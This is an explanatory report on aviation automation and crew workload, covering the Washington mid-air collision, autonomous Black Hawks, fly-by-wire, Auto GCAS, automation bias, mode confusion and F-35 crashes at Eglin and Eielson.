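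Investigators wearing goggles similar to the crew's on a nearby rooftop could see aircraft more than 16 miles away, but found it hard to tell which was nearest because each appeared as a point of light. During the last 33 seconds, the airliner was outside the instructor's 40-degree view unless he turned his head to the left. It also hardly seemed to move, because the two aircraft were on a collision course.

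Radio interference cut the word "circling" from the controller's first message, which was the clearest clue that the airliner would not come straight in. Later, somebody in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction to pass behind the airliner. The two aircraft were also on different frequencies, so the airliner's pilots could hear the controller but not the helicopter's replies.

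### How much of it was workload?

The NTSB named workload in the control tower as a cause of the crash. One controller was doing two jobs, handling both airplanes and helicopters, and told investigators he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the crash. A helicopter then left the area, so he did not ask for help. About 90 seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, and there were 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. The tower had enough staff to split the jobs, but the supervisor had chosen not to. The NTSB thinks that more than two hours in that role without a break had dulled the supervisor's attention.

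Workload probably contributed in the helicopter too, but the evidence is thinner. In the 47 seconds before the first traffic call, the instructor reported the helicopter's position, coached the pilot on pedals, a turn and her height, and pointed out a crane. He may have been too busy to look properly before answering the call. But he had nearly two minutes after it, and used some of that time to remark on how many aircraft were lined up to land. He seems to have had time to look for the airliner, but no reason to look left.

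The NTSB also had an Army pilot fly the same stretch in a simulator with similar wind. He rated the workload 4 out of 10 on the Bedford scale, meaning he had only some spare capacity. He said it would probably have been 2 without the wind, and 1 in daylight without the wind. This was one pilot's judgement, and only 38 of his 646 flying hours were in that model of Black Hawk, so he may have found it harder than a more practised pilot would. But the simulator did not reproduce the city's lights well, which probably made keeping a lookout easier than in the real flight.

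The airliner's pilots were busy too. The NTSB asked two airline crews to fly the approach in a simulator, and they rated the workload of the straight approach to runway 1 at 1 or 2. With the turn to runway 33, recorded radio calls and a traffic warning, one crew's ratings rose to 5 and 4. Both members of the other crew rated the workload at 7, meaning intolerable, and their captain abandoned the landing after searching for traffic left him too high. The warning was meant to help, but it also gave the pilots another task when they were already busy.

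The other main causes did not depend on how much spare capacity the crews had. The FAA had put a helicopter route close beneath an approach path and had failed to act on warnings about it. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how much the permitted errors in their altimeters could add up to. The airliner's collision-avoidance system could announce traffic but was designed not to give climb or descend instructions below 900 feet.

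The helicopter's pilots carried tablets with an app that could have warned them of the airliner 48 seconds before the collision. Army pilots told investigators that flying so low kept them too busy to watch a tablet, and their helmets could not receive the tablet's audio.

Automation that held height and heading in the wind would have relieved the pilot of much of the flying and the instructor of much of the coaching, but it might not have prevented the collision. If it had taken its height from the same pressure system, it would have flown steadily about 100 feet too high, and it would not have given the instructor a reason to look left. Better traffic warnings address the fatal mistake more directly. In the NTSB's simulations, letting a newer system on the airliner give avoidance instructions at lower altitude cut the risk of collision by more than 90 per cent.

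### A Black Hawk that can fly without pilots

Sikorsky, which makes the Black Hawk, has developed a flight system called MATRIX that can fly the helicopter from take-off to landing. It began in a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme to build a kit for automating existing aircraft. In February 2022 Sikorsky and DARPA flew a Black Hawk with nobody on board for the first time, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75*. Officials hope to apply what they learn to the MV-75, a new Army aircraft with tilting rotors.

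According to AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk*, a soldier who was not a pilot used a tablet to direct one of these helicopters during cargo flights and practice casualty evacuations at a 2025 exercise. In March 2026 the Army received its own Black Hawk with the system, the H-60Mx, which can fly with pilots, with a crew supervising from the ground, or by itself. Taylor (2026) reports in *Autonomy suite integrated on UH-60MX Black Hawk helicopter for U.S. Army* that the aircraft has fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands as electronic signals. This also makes it easier for a computer to move the controls.

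Alaska Native News' *Army Aviation Takes Major Leap With Delivery of First Autonomous-Ready Black Hawk* claims that the system "dramatically reduces pilot workload" and lets crews concentrate on the mission, but it gives no measurements. The simulator flight for the NTSB suggests the claim is plausible, since removing the wind alone would have lowered that pilot's rating from 4 to about 2. But monitoring an automatic system also takes attention, and a fair test would measure crews' spare capacity as they flew the same mission with and without it. The Army's announced tests cover control from the ground, flight in poor visibility and complex missions.

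The Army also plans to cut thousands of aviation posts in its 2026 and 2027 budget years while it expands autonomous aviation, AVweb reports. If automation replaces one of two pilots, the one who remains may be no less busy than before.

Development has continued since the delivery, with more than one supplier. In November 2026, Ryan's *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* reported tests in Tennessee in which a Black Hawk landed autonomously, followed the terrain, avoided obstacles and accepted mission changes from a remote operator. These tests apparently involved a different company, Near Earth Autonomy. A month earlier, Airbus had announced the seventh flight test of an uncrewed version of its smaller UH-72. Airbus said operators in separate places could control the aircraft (Seapower Magazine, *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest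 Autonomous Flight Test*, 2026).

Sikorsky has also built the U-Hawk, a Black Hawk with cargo doors in place of the cockpit. The Vanguard USA's *Sikorsky's cockpitless U-Hawk enters flight test program* cites two accounts from October 2026, one that the aircraft had entered flight testing and another, four days earlier, that it had yet to fly. These could both be true, because a test programme usually begins on the ground. Aviation Week's *Sikorsky Outlines New Black Hawk Upgrade Plans* lists autonomy software among the changes meant to keep Black Hawks with cockpits in service past 2050.

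### A scout helicopter that still needed people

In 2023 Mitre, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published a more cautious forecast about a different job. The Army was developing an armed scout helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, and wanted to know whether the aircraft could operate without pilots. The researchers used development documents, academic papers and Army performance measures, and interviewed air cavalry crews. C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reported their conclusion that full autonomy would fail to perform more than three-quarters of the tasks faithfully by 2030. For 2040 they still counted at least 10 high-risk and 18 medium-risk obstacles.

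The main weaknesses were in perceiving the scene, making decisions and working out what other people intended. John Wurts, an engineer at Mitre, explained that a scout has to understand what the commander wants to know and judge what is worth reporting. It also has to follow up things that look odd, which he called "tactical curiosity". Major General Walter Rugen, whose team was responsible for the helicopter, said that soldiers would remain quicker than computers in that role until about 2030. Rugen was developing an aircraft with a cockpit, and the cavalry crews were being asked about their own jobs, so both had an interest in the answer.

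The study's figures for 2030 were forecasts made when the software was much weaker than it is now, and they may prove too pessimistic. But the Black Hawk flights since then do not refute the forecast. The automated helicopters took off, followed terrain, avoided obstacles, delivered cargo and landed, mostly on tasks that people had set, but they have not demonstrated that they can decide which of several vehicles in a village to examine more closely.

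The Army cancelled the scout helicopter in February 2024, arguing that drones and satellites had changed reconnaissance. That decision fits Mitre's findings. According to C4ISRNET, people could contribute from inside the helicopter or from far away, so the study supported keeping them in charge of scouting but didn't show that they had to be on board.

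## Which tasks has automation already taken over, and what did crews gain?

Mitre studied whether machines could do the whole job of the scout helicopter's crew. Fighter crews already rely on automation to keep the aircraft within its limits, help land it, combine its sensor readings and, in an emergency, pull it away from the ground. The system that prevents collisions with the ground took 30 years to reach service, partly because pilots did not want a computer taking the controls.

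### Fly-by-wire

In older fighters, rods and cables ran from the stick to the control surfaces or to the hydraulic pistons that moved them. With fly-by-wire, the stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which calculates how far to move each surface. An F-16 pilot pulls the stick to set how hard the aircraft should turn, in g. The computer measures the actual turn and moves the tail until it matches.

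This let designers build aircraft that a pilot could not control unaided. If a gust raises the nose of a stable aircraft, the tail pushes it back down, but the same effect resists the pilot in a hard turn. The F-16's designers balanced it so that, below the speed of sound, its nose tends to keep rising once it starts to rise. This makes the aircraft more agile, and the computer keeps the nose under control by correcting it many times a second.

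The computer also enforces limits. An F-16 can pull up to 9g at high speed, but the computer allows less as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle, and it is designed to keep that angle below about 25 degrees. In a turning fight, the pilot can therefore pull the stick fully back while looking over a shoulder at the opponent, without having to judge from the shaking of the airframe how close the wing is to stalling.

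The protection has gaps. An F-16 pilot can still lose control by climbing steeply until hardly any air flows over the tail, and the cockpit has an override switch for rocking the nose back down. The F/A-18 has a switch that lets the pilot exceed the normal g limit by about a third, for instance to avoid hitting the ground. The limiter protects the airframe, not the pilot, who can lose consciousness in a turn the computer allows.

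### Landing on a ship

A pilot landing on an aircraft carrier has to catch a wire with a hook under the plane's tail, on a deck that is moving away and may also be rolling and heaving. Traditionally, the pilot holds the wing at a fixed angle to the air and adjusts height mainly with the throttle. Adding power also changes the speed and the pitch of the nose, so one correction leads to others, as in a hovering helicopter.

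The US Navy's Precision Landing Mode, originally called Magic Carpet, separates these effects on the F/A-18 Super Hornet. When the pilot moves the stick, the flaps and other surfaces add or remove lift directly, while an automatic throttle keeps the wing at a constant angle to the oncoming air. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the aircraft stays on its descent path. A symbol in the pilot's line of sight shows where that path leads relative to the moving ship.

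Navy officials have said that pilots used to make two or three hundred small corrections in the last 18 seconds of an approach, and that the new mode cut this to ten or twenty. The officials were promoting their own programme, but other Navy pilots grade every carrier landing, so a false claim would soon have been exposed. The Navy has since stopped requiring trainee jet pilots to land on a carrier before they earn their wings, partly because of this software.

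The Harrier, a jet that could land vertically, was even harder to fly. In the hover, the pilot's left hand had to move between the throttle, which controlled height, and a lever beside it that set the angle of the engine's nozzles. Grabbing the wrong one could cause a crash. The pilot used the right hand and feet to control small jets of air that kept the aircraft level and pointed it into the wind. If the wind came too far from one side, the Harrier could roll over faster than the pilot could stop it.

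In 2002 the Los Angeles Times counted 143 noncombat Harrier accidents since 1971, which had killed 45 US Marines. Engine failures and poor maintenance caused some of the accidents, so these totals overstate the danger of hovering by hand.

The F-35B, which replaces the Harrier, also hovers, but its pilot no longer controls the nozzles. The pilot pulls the stick back to go up, pushes it forward to go down, and moves it sideways to slide sideways. A left-hand control sets forward speed. With both controls centred, the aircraft stays where it is. The computer works out what the engine, the nozzles and the lift fan behind the cockpit must do.

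British researchers developed this scheme over many years with a modified Harrier, at first at Bedford. Harrier pilots moving to the F-35B had to unlearn controlling height with the left hand, but those who have flown both aircraft generally describe the F-35B as far easier to hover. The pilot of an F-35B or a Super Hornet still chooses where to land, can see whether the aircraft is going there, and can abandon the landing.

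### Sensor fusion

A fighter's radar measures distance well, while its infrared camera measures direction well but distance badly. Its warning receiver can often recognise the type of radar that is transmitting, which suggests what kind of aircraft is carrying it. In older jets, the pilot compared several displays to judge whether three symbols stood for one aircraft or three.

In the F-35, software does this comparison. It first converts all the readings to the same time and coordinate system, since both aircraft move between readings. It then works out which readings belong to the same object, combines them into one track, and estimates what the object is.

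The combining step gives more weight to the more accurate sensor. Suppose the radar puts an aircraft at a bearing of 31.0 degrees, with a typical error of 0.6 degrees, and the camera puts it at 30.0 degrees, with a typical error of 0.2 degrees. A standard method weights each reading by one divided by the square of its error. The camera's error is a third of the radar's, so its reading gets nine times the weight. The combined bearing is (31.0 + 9 × 30.0) / 10 = 30.1 degrees, and the radar still supplies the distance.

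Matching the readings to objects is harder than averaging them. The software can wrongly combine readings from two aircraft flying close together and show the pilot one, or fail to match two readings of the same aircraft and show two. The Pentagon's testing office reported the second error in early F-35 software, and pilots sometimes switched off a sensor to get rid of the extra tracks.

F-35 pilots often name the fused picture as the best thing about the aircraft. Many of them are serving officers or work for the manufacturer, so they have reasons to praise it, and the armed forces have published little about how much attention it saves. It is plausible that fusion saves attention, because pilots in the Swedish simulator flew less accurately when the tactical display became more complex, and fusion removes some of that complexity before the pilot sees it.

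Pilots can't check a fused picture as easily as they can check a hover. At long range they can't see the other aircraft out of the window, and a wrong identification looks as clear on the display as a right one. Fly-by-wire and landing aids relieve the pilot of handling the aircraft, whereas fusion takes over some of the thinking behind decisions to shoot.

### Auto GCAS

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, lost track of which way is up, or fixed their attention on something else. Accident investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, cites US Air Force statistics on its *Auto GCAS* page that attribute 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

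*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a US defence study from 2005–06 that found the crash rate unchanged despite numerous ground warning systems. Pilots turned off systems that gave too many false alarms. Unconscious pilots could not respond to any alarm, and disoriented pilots might respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

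The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control for a few seconds and then returns it to the pilot. It uses the aircraft's navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map and predict its path. It then builds a profile of the ground the aircraft could hit, given its position and manoeuvre. Using a model of the F-16's performance, it predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with this profile. If recovery is about to become impossible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

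An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 14 kilometres a minute needs about 180 metres of height to level out at 5g, according to a simplified calculation that assumes constant speed and an immediate pull. From a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it needs about 650 metres. A real system must allow more height, because rolling the wings level takes time and the aircraft covers over 230 metres every second.

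### Why it waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots dive toward the ground to attack targets and fly close to it to hide from radar. A system that pulled up whenever the ground looked close would spoil attacks and might expose the aircraft to enemy missiles. In 1997 a joint American and Swedish team tried defining "too close" by time instead of height, the measure engineers had used before.

Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which let the engineers check whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Pilots would accept a recovery as long as it was hard and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, and they found anything earlier a nuisance.

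The engineers then had to allow for all the system's errors within those 1.5 seconds. The recovery may need to start sooner because the map is slightly wrong, the aircraft is not exactly where the navigation system puts it, or it pulls up less sharply than the model predicts. In the 30-degree dive above, an aircraft loses about 175 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery has to begin between roughly 180 and 355 metres above the ground. If the errors had needed a bigger margin, the system could not have been both safe and acceptable.

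*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. The system must not endanger the pilot or the aircraft, and it must not interfere with the mission. Preventing a crash ranks third, even though it is the system's purpose.

This ranking means accepting some crashes that an earlier or bolder recovery might have prevented. But pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, as they did with the warning systems. A system that misses a few crashes and stays on will probably save more people than one that would catch every crash but annoys pilots into disabling it.

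### From resistance to service

Work began in 1984 with a version that used radar to measure height and covered only some kinds of flying. Engineers added the terrain map in the early 1990s. US funding ran out in 1996, and the team found a partner in Sweden. In 1998 the team tested a version that covered the F-16's full range of flight, but the programme gained urgency only in 2003, when the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents.

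Pilots contributed to the delay. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI), describes "fierce resistance" from them despite the lives at stake. According to the slides, the developers built trust by interviewing and surveying pilots, showing them how the system worked, and repeatedly revising the design.

The system entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that early the next year it was credited with its first rescue, of an F-16 over Syria. A later rescue is much better known because the Air Force released the cockpit video. The pilot was a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard. In *Automation saves another pilot*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, he recalls rolling, pulling and watching his instructor.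 The g-force then made him black out, and the jet headed for the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the system had begun to roll the wings level when he regained consciousness and pulled up himself.

### How many pilots has it saved?

The highest count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Tal Galor, who heads its Israeli business, credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s when she announced a contract to fit it to Israeli jets, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. A Lockheed Martin web page, parts of which date from 2019 or earlier, gives the same totals, so her figures may be several years old. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s.

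These figures are lower than the number of times the system has pulled an aircraft up, because people count a rescue only when they think the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. A crash was almost certain if the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but less so if the pilot was awake and might have noticed the danger a second later.

The system's record is close to what its backers predicted. Before it entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the fleet. It has already saved more than 10 people. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these fatal crashes, a figure that Lyons and colleagues describe as a design target, set against past accidents. To check that figure in service, somebody would have to count both the crashes the system prevented and those it didn't.

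DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that the F-35 would get its own version of the automatic ground collision avoidance system seven years ahead of schedule. The F-35 programme office expected it to prevent more than 26 collisions over the fleet's life. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) said the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version.

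### Why pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California who knew the system well. The pilots said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its wings-level pull was the manoeuvre they would have chosen themselves. Two arrowheads on their display moved closer together as a recovery approached, so they could tell when the system was about to take over.

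These interviews covered small numbers of specialists, and the interviewing team included people from the organisations developing the system. Test pilots had also helped to set the 1.5-second limit, so they were judging a system built to suit them. Evidence from ordinary squadrons is therefore more informative. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They found that most accepted the system, and that reports of lives saved helped to persuade them.

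*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* analyses a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Only about 12 per cent said the system had ever activated on them, so most of the pilots must have based their opinions on training, videos and other people's stories. The paper found only a medium-sized link between how easy pilots thought the system was to use and how useful they thought it was, which is unsurprising because the system normally requires them to do nothing.

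Niedober and colleagues asked how much automation people would accept, on a scale from 1, where the human does nearly everything, to 10, where the computer acts alone and decides whether to tell anyone. For Auto GCAS, 12 of 15 engineers chose level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did. In a related study, 65 per cent of pilots also chose level 7, so most were willing to let a computer take the controls for this one purpose. Niedober and colleagues conclude that the engineers understood the pilots, but only 46 per cent of the engineers correctly guessed that pilots would choose level 7.

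Pilots may also fly more aggressively near the ground if they believe that Auto GCAS will always step in. Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrowheads could encourage this by showing exactly how much room is left. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, which still requires watching the ground. Auto GCAS therefore saves lives but doesn't free much attention for the battle.

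### What the accepted systems have in common

Each of these systems does a narrow job that a pilot can describe in a sentence. They differ more in how easily the pilot can check and overrule them.

| System | How the pilot can tell whether it is working | How the pilot can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Fly-by-wire limits | The aircraft turns hard without losing control | Some fighters have a switch for exceeding a limit |
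| Carrier landing mode | The aircraft stays on its path to the deck | Switch the mode off or abandon the landing |
| F-35B hover control | The aircraft stays where the pilot put it | Move the controls, though the computer still carries out the command |
| Sensor fusion | Compare the picture with single sensors or other aircraft | Ignore a track or switch off a sensor |
| Auto GCAS | The aircraft clears the ground | Override the recovery or switch the system off |

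Sensor fusion fits the pattern least well, because its early false tracks amounted to false alarms. Pilots accepted it anyway, probably because they would otherwise have had to do the same work in their heads. An easy override also matters less for fly-by-wire, because pilots cannot fly an unstable jet without it. Few false alarms and a visible result probably matter more to pilots than being able to switch a system off, although the trust studies covered only Auto GCAS and did not compare these features directly.

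### Software that gives advice

With a system that only gives advice, unlike Auto GCAS, pilots have to read or hear the advice, understand it and decide whether to follow it, often when they have little attention to spare. Joseph Lyons, the Air Force researcher who led the study of test pilots, has compared Auto GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that used to offer help on office computers. In Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, he says the paper clip annoyed people because it did not share their aims and "got in their way".

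In the 1980s, DARPA tried to build an adviser for fighter pilots called the Pilot's Associate. Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025), by two defence analysts, traces it to a large AI programme that began in 1983. The adviser was meant to help with every decision in the cockpit, using five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One planned the mission, one monitored the aircraft, one assessed the situation, one recommended tactics, and one communicated with the pilot.

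The five programs did not coordinate well and sometimes gave the pilot contradictory recommendations. For example, a tactics program might recommend chasing an opponent while a fuel-monitoring program recommended going home. Both recommendations could be right by their programs' own rules, and the pilot would have to choose between them while fighting. The software also misread some manoeuvres and so made wrong predictions about where aircraft would go. Computers of the time struggled to keep up with a fight, and speech recognition was limited by cockpit noise and a small vocabulary.

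The project advanced speech recognition, but the Associate was never robust enough for real missions. Computers are now much faster and recognize speech much better, which removes two of the Associate's problems. A modern adviser would still need some way to weigh reasonable goals that conflict, such as saving fuel and taking a chance to shoot.

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an iPad assistant with a much narrower task. When something goes wrong with the aircraft, it searches the manuals and emergency procedures and returns guidance within seconds, according to FlightGlobal. Pilots would otherwise have to leaf through checklists while flying. Stanford's researchers used a simulator to test the assistant on rare and cascading failures, which would be too dangerous to create in the air.

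Twenty-four test-pilot students then flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through safety scenarios with and without the assistant. The researchers wanted to know how it affected the students' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose failures with unclear causes. In early 2026 they were still analysing the results, which they planned to publish in an academic paper. Until then, the claims for the assistant are hopes held by people involved in the project. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory that built it, says such systems will make flying safer for everyone. Major John Alora, who helps to run the joint research studio, expects airlines to use them too.

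The claims about the automated Black Hawk lacked a comparison like this one, with and without the assistant. But the crew of a business jet with no enemy nearby has far more time to read a tablet than a fighter crew would, and the Army pilots at Washington were too busy to watch theirs. Speed is also only part of the benefit. If the assistant quickly finds the procedure for the wrong failure, the crew may be worse off than if they had searched the manual slowly, so the results need to include how often the assistant's guidance was wrong and whether the students noticed.

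## When has automation made the crew's job harder or more dangerous?

Engineers automate the parts of a job that they can specify precisely, and these tend to be the easy parts. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who distrust human operators try to remove them, but still leave them every task the designers could not work out how to automate. She was a psychologist writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

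### Out of practice when it matters

Bainbridge argued that timing and touch fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a machine may have become a beginner again. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. When the machine fails, an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction, and undoing those corrections is extra work. People also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

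Crews also need to know what is going on when they take over from automation. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on whatever the instruments show at that moment.

Monitoring is hard even when it is the human's only task, because highly motivated people still can't watch something attentively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

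Bainbridge's most serious objection is that when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its reasoning as it goes along, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for its answers. She calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The problem is much bigger for software that picks targets than for an autopilot that holds height, because a pilot can check height at a glance.

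She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She wanted machines to fail obviously, because an automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. If a failure could develop within seconds, she thought the response had to be automatic. She also expected the most reliable systems to need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

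Her paper is an argument supported by studies of industrial operators. Unlike those operators, fighter pilots are seldom idle during a fight, and they handle the controls on every sortie. The paper's warning about boredom applies better to a long flight on autopilot than to the minute before a bomb release.

### People kept out of the loop

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. They gave people navigation decisions to make and varied how much an expert system helped. Some people decided alone, some received the system's advice, some approved its choices, some could only veto them, and some left the decisions entirely to the system. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

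People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had left everything to the program knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely reason was the change from working on the problem to passively receiving an answer. People who kept more control over the decision lost less awareness.

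The task was much slower and safer than combat, so the effect may not be the same size in a cockpit. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* later reported a similar pattern, in which people whose actions had been automated recovered badly from a failure. Both experiments suggest that showing pilots correct information is not enough to prepare them to take over.

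### Trusting the machine over the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It may lead someone to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong instruction even though other instruments contradict it.

In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a symbol and managed fuel on a screen while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but about 33 per cent when it stayed constant. People who had only the engines to watch did well, so boredom alone did not explain the missed failures. The volunteers with several tasks apparently shifted their attention to those that seemed to need it, which was sensible but made them more likely to miss a failure of the automation.

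Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who had an automatic monitoring aid with students who had none. Both groups could see gauges that were always right. Students without the aid noticed nearly every event, while those with it noticed only about six in ten of the events it failed to report. Around two-thirds of the students with the aid also followed its instructions when these contradicted the gauges.

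Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator that gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, pilots had said that such a warning alone would not be enough to act on. The other engine readings were normal, but every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown.

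These experiments measured performance when the aid was wrong, and an aid that is right 99 times in 100 may still improve results overall. A pilot with a fire warning has reason to act quickly, because ignoring a real fire is worse than shutting down a healthy engine. Checking the aid also adds work. Bainbridge cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

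People's tendency to rely too much on AI may depend on how familiar they are with it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice that sometimes came from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most about AI. Few of the participants were aircrew, and none was in danger.

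Kahn (2025) concludes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that placing a person in front of a machine does not make its use safe, and can defeat the machine's purpose of relieving someone under stress. She thinks armed forces can do better than civilian firms because they control how they test their systems and train the people who use them.

### The same number in the wrong mode

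Mode confusion is a crew's mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Endsley lists the crash as a possible case of mode confusion in slides on automation and awareness, because the crew may have selected a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees.

The pilots set the descent rate and the descent angle with the same knob. The panel showed "33" for a rate of 3,300 feet a minute and "3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees, with a small label for the mode. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees means losing about 850 feet a minute. If the crew meant to set the angle but were in the descent-rate mode, the aircraft would have been descending almost four times as fast as they intended. The autopilot carried out the instruction exactly.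 Airbus later changed the panel to show the descent rate with four digits.

### Eglin, May 2020

On the night of 19 May 2020, an F-35A crashed while landing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot ejected and survived. He had left the mode that holds a selected speed engaged at 202 knots, and the jet touched down at that speed, about 50 knots too fast.

Lift rises with the square of speed, so at 202 knots instead of about 152, a wing at the same angle to the air produces some 77 per cent more lift. The jet therefore had to fly with its nose much lower to stay on the same descent path. It was far too flat when it reached the runway, and it pitched down hard and bounced. The pilot tried to steady the nose, but his stick movements soon got out of step with the jet's pitching. He selected full afterburner and pulled back to climb away, but the tail surfaces did not raise the nose, and he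 ejected.

*Eglin F-35 Crash Blamed on Landing Speed* (Tirpak, 2020) reports that excessive speed was the primary cause of the crash. The contributing factors were faulty flight-control logic, the helmet display, the oxygen system and improper training. The helmet display was misaligned with the runway, so the pilot was working to correct for it during the last part of the approach. Investigators also thought he was tired and that breathing through the oxygen system had added to his fatigue.

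The pilot erred by landing in a mode unsuitable for landing and missing the speed on his display. The mode worked as he had set it, but it removed a clue to his speed that he might have had on a manual approach, where he would have been moving the throttle. The flight-control software contributed separately after the bounce, when its commands to the tail conflicted with his. He could not have known this would happen, because nobody had discovered the fault and his training had not covered it.

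It is hard to say whether better software would have saved the jet. The fault would probably have stayed hidden if the pilot had landed at the right speed, and a pilot who arrives 50 knots too fast may crash even if the controls work perfectly. The published findings do support blaming both the software and the landing speed.

### Eielson, January 2025

The pilot who lost an F-35A at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025 had far more time to think. After take-off in severe cold, the nose wheel jammed at an angle and would not retract properly because water had contaminated the landing gear's hydraulic fluid and frozen. He worked through his checklists, then spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer.

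They decided that he should touch the main wheels on the runway and take off again to try to straighten the nose wheel. He did this twice without success. But ice had also formed in the main landing gear. The struts in this gear compress under the jet's weight and extend when it takes off, and the computer uses sensors that detect their position to determine whether the jet is flying. After the second attempt, ice stopped the struts from extending fully, so the sensors wrongly indicated that the jet was on the ground.

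A fly-by-wire aircraft needs different control rules on the ground. In the air, the computer moves the tail until the jet turns or pitches as much as the pilot asks. On a runway, the jet can't respond that way, so the same rule could drive the tail to its limit. At Eielson, the computer switched to its ground rules while the jet was in the air. The jet became uncontrollable and the pilot ejected.

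The pilot was in practice and had the engineers' advice. Bainbridge's plant operator could take over from the computer by switching to manual, but the pilot could not, because his stick reached the control surfaces only through the computer. The software applied its rules correctly to false information. The pilot could not see the ice inside the struts, and he had no warning that another touchdown might change how the controls behaved.

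A Lockheed Martin maintenance newsletter had described in 2024 how extreme cold could upset these sensors and make the aircraft hard to control. The accident board concluded that if the people on the call had consulted the newsletter, they would probably have recommended a final landing or a planned ejection instead of the second attempt. The board blamed the accident on their decision, the contaminated fluid and poor maintenance supervision.

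Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, explains in *Cold Comfort Conference Call* that the published report does not come from a safety investigation. The Air Force runs a separate safety investigation and keeps that report confidential. The safety report may contain more about the software, so outsiders can't tell whether the Air Force now considers the switching rule itself unsafe.

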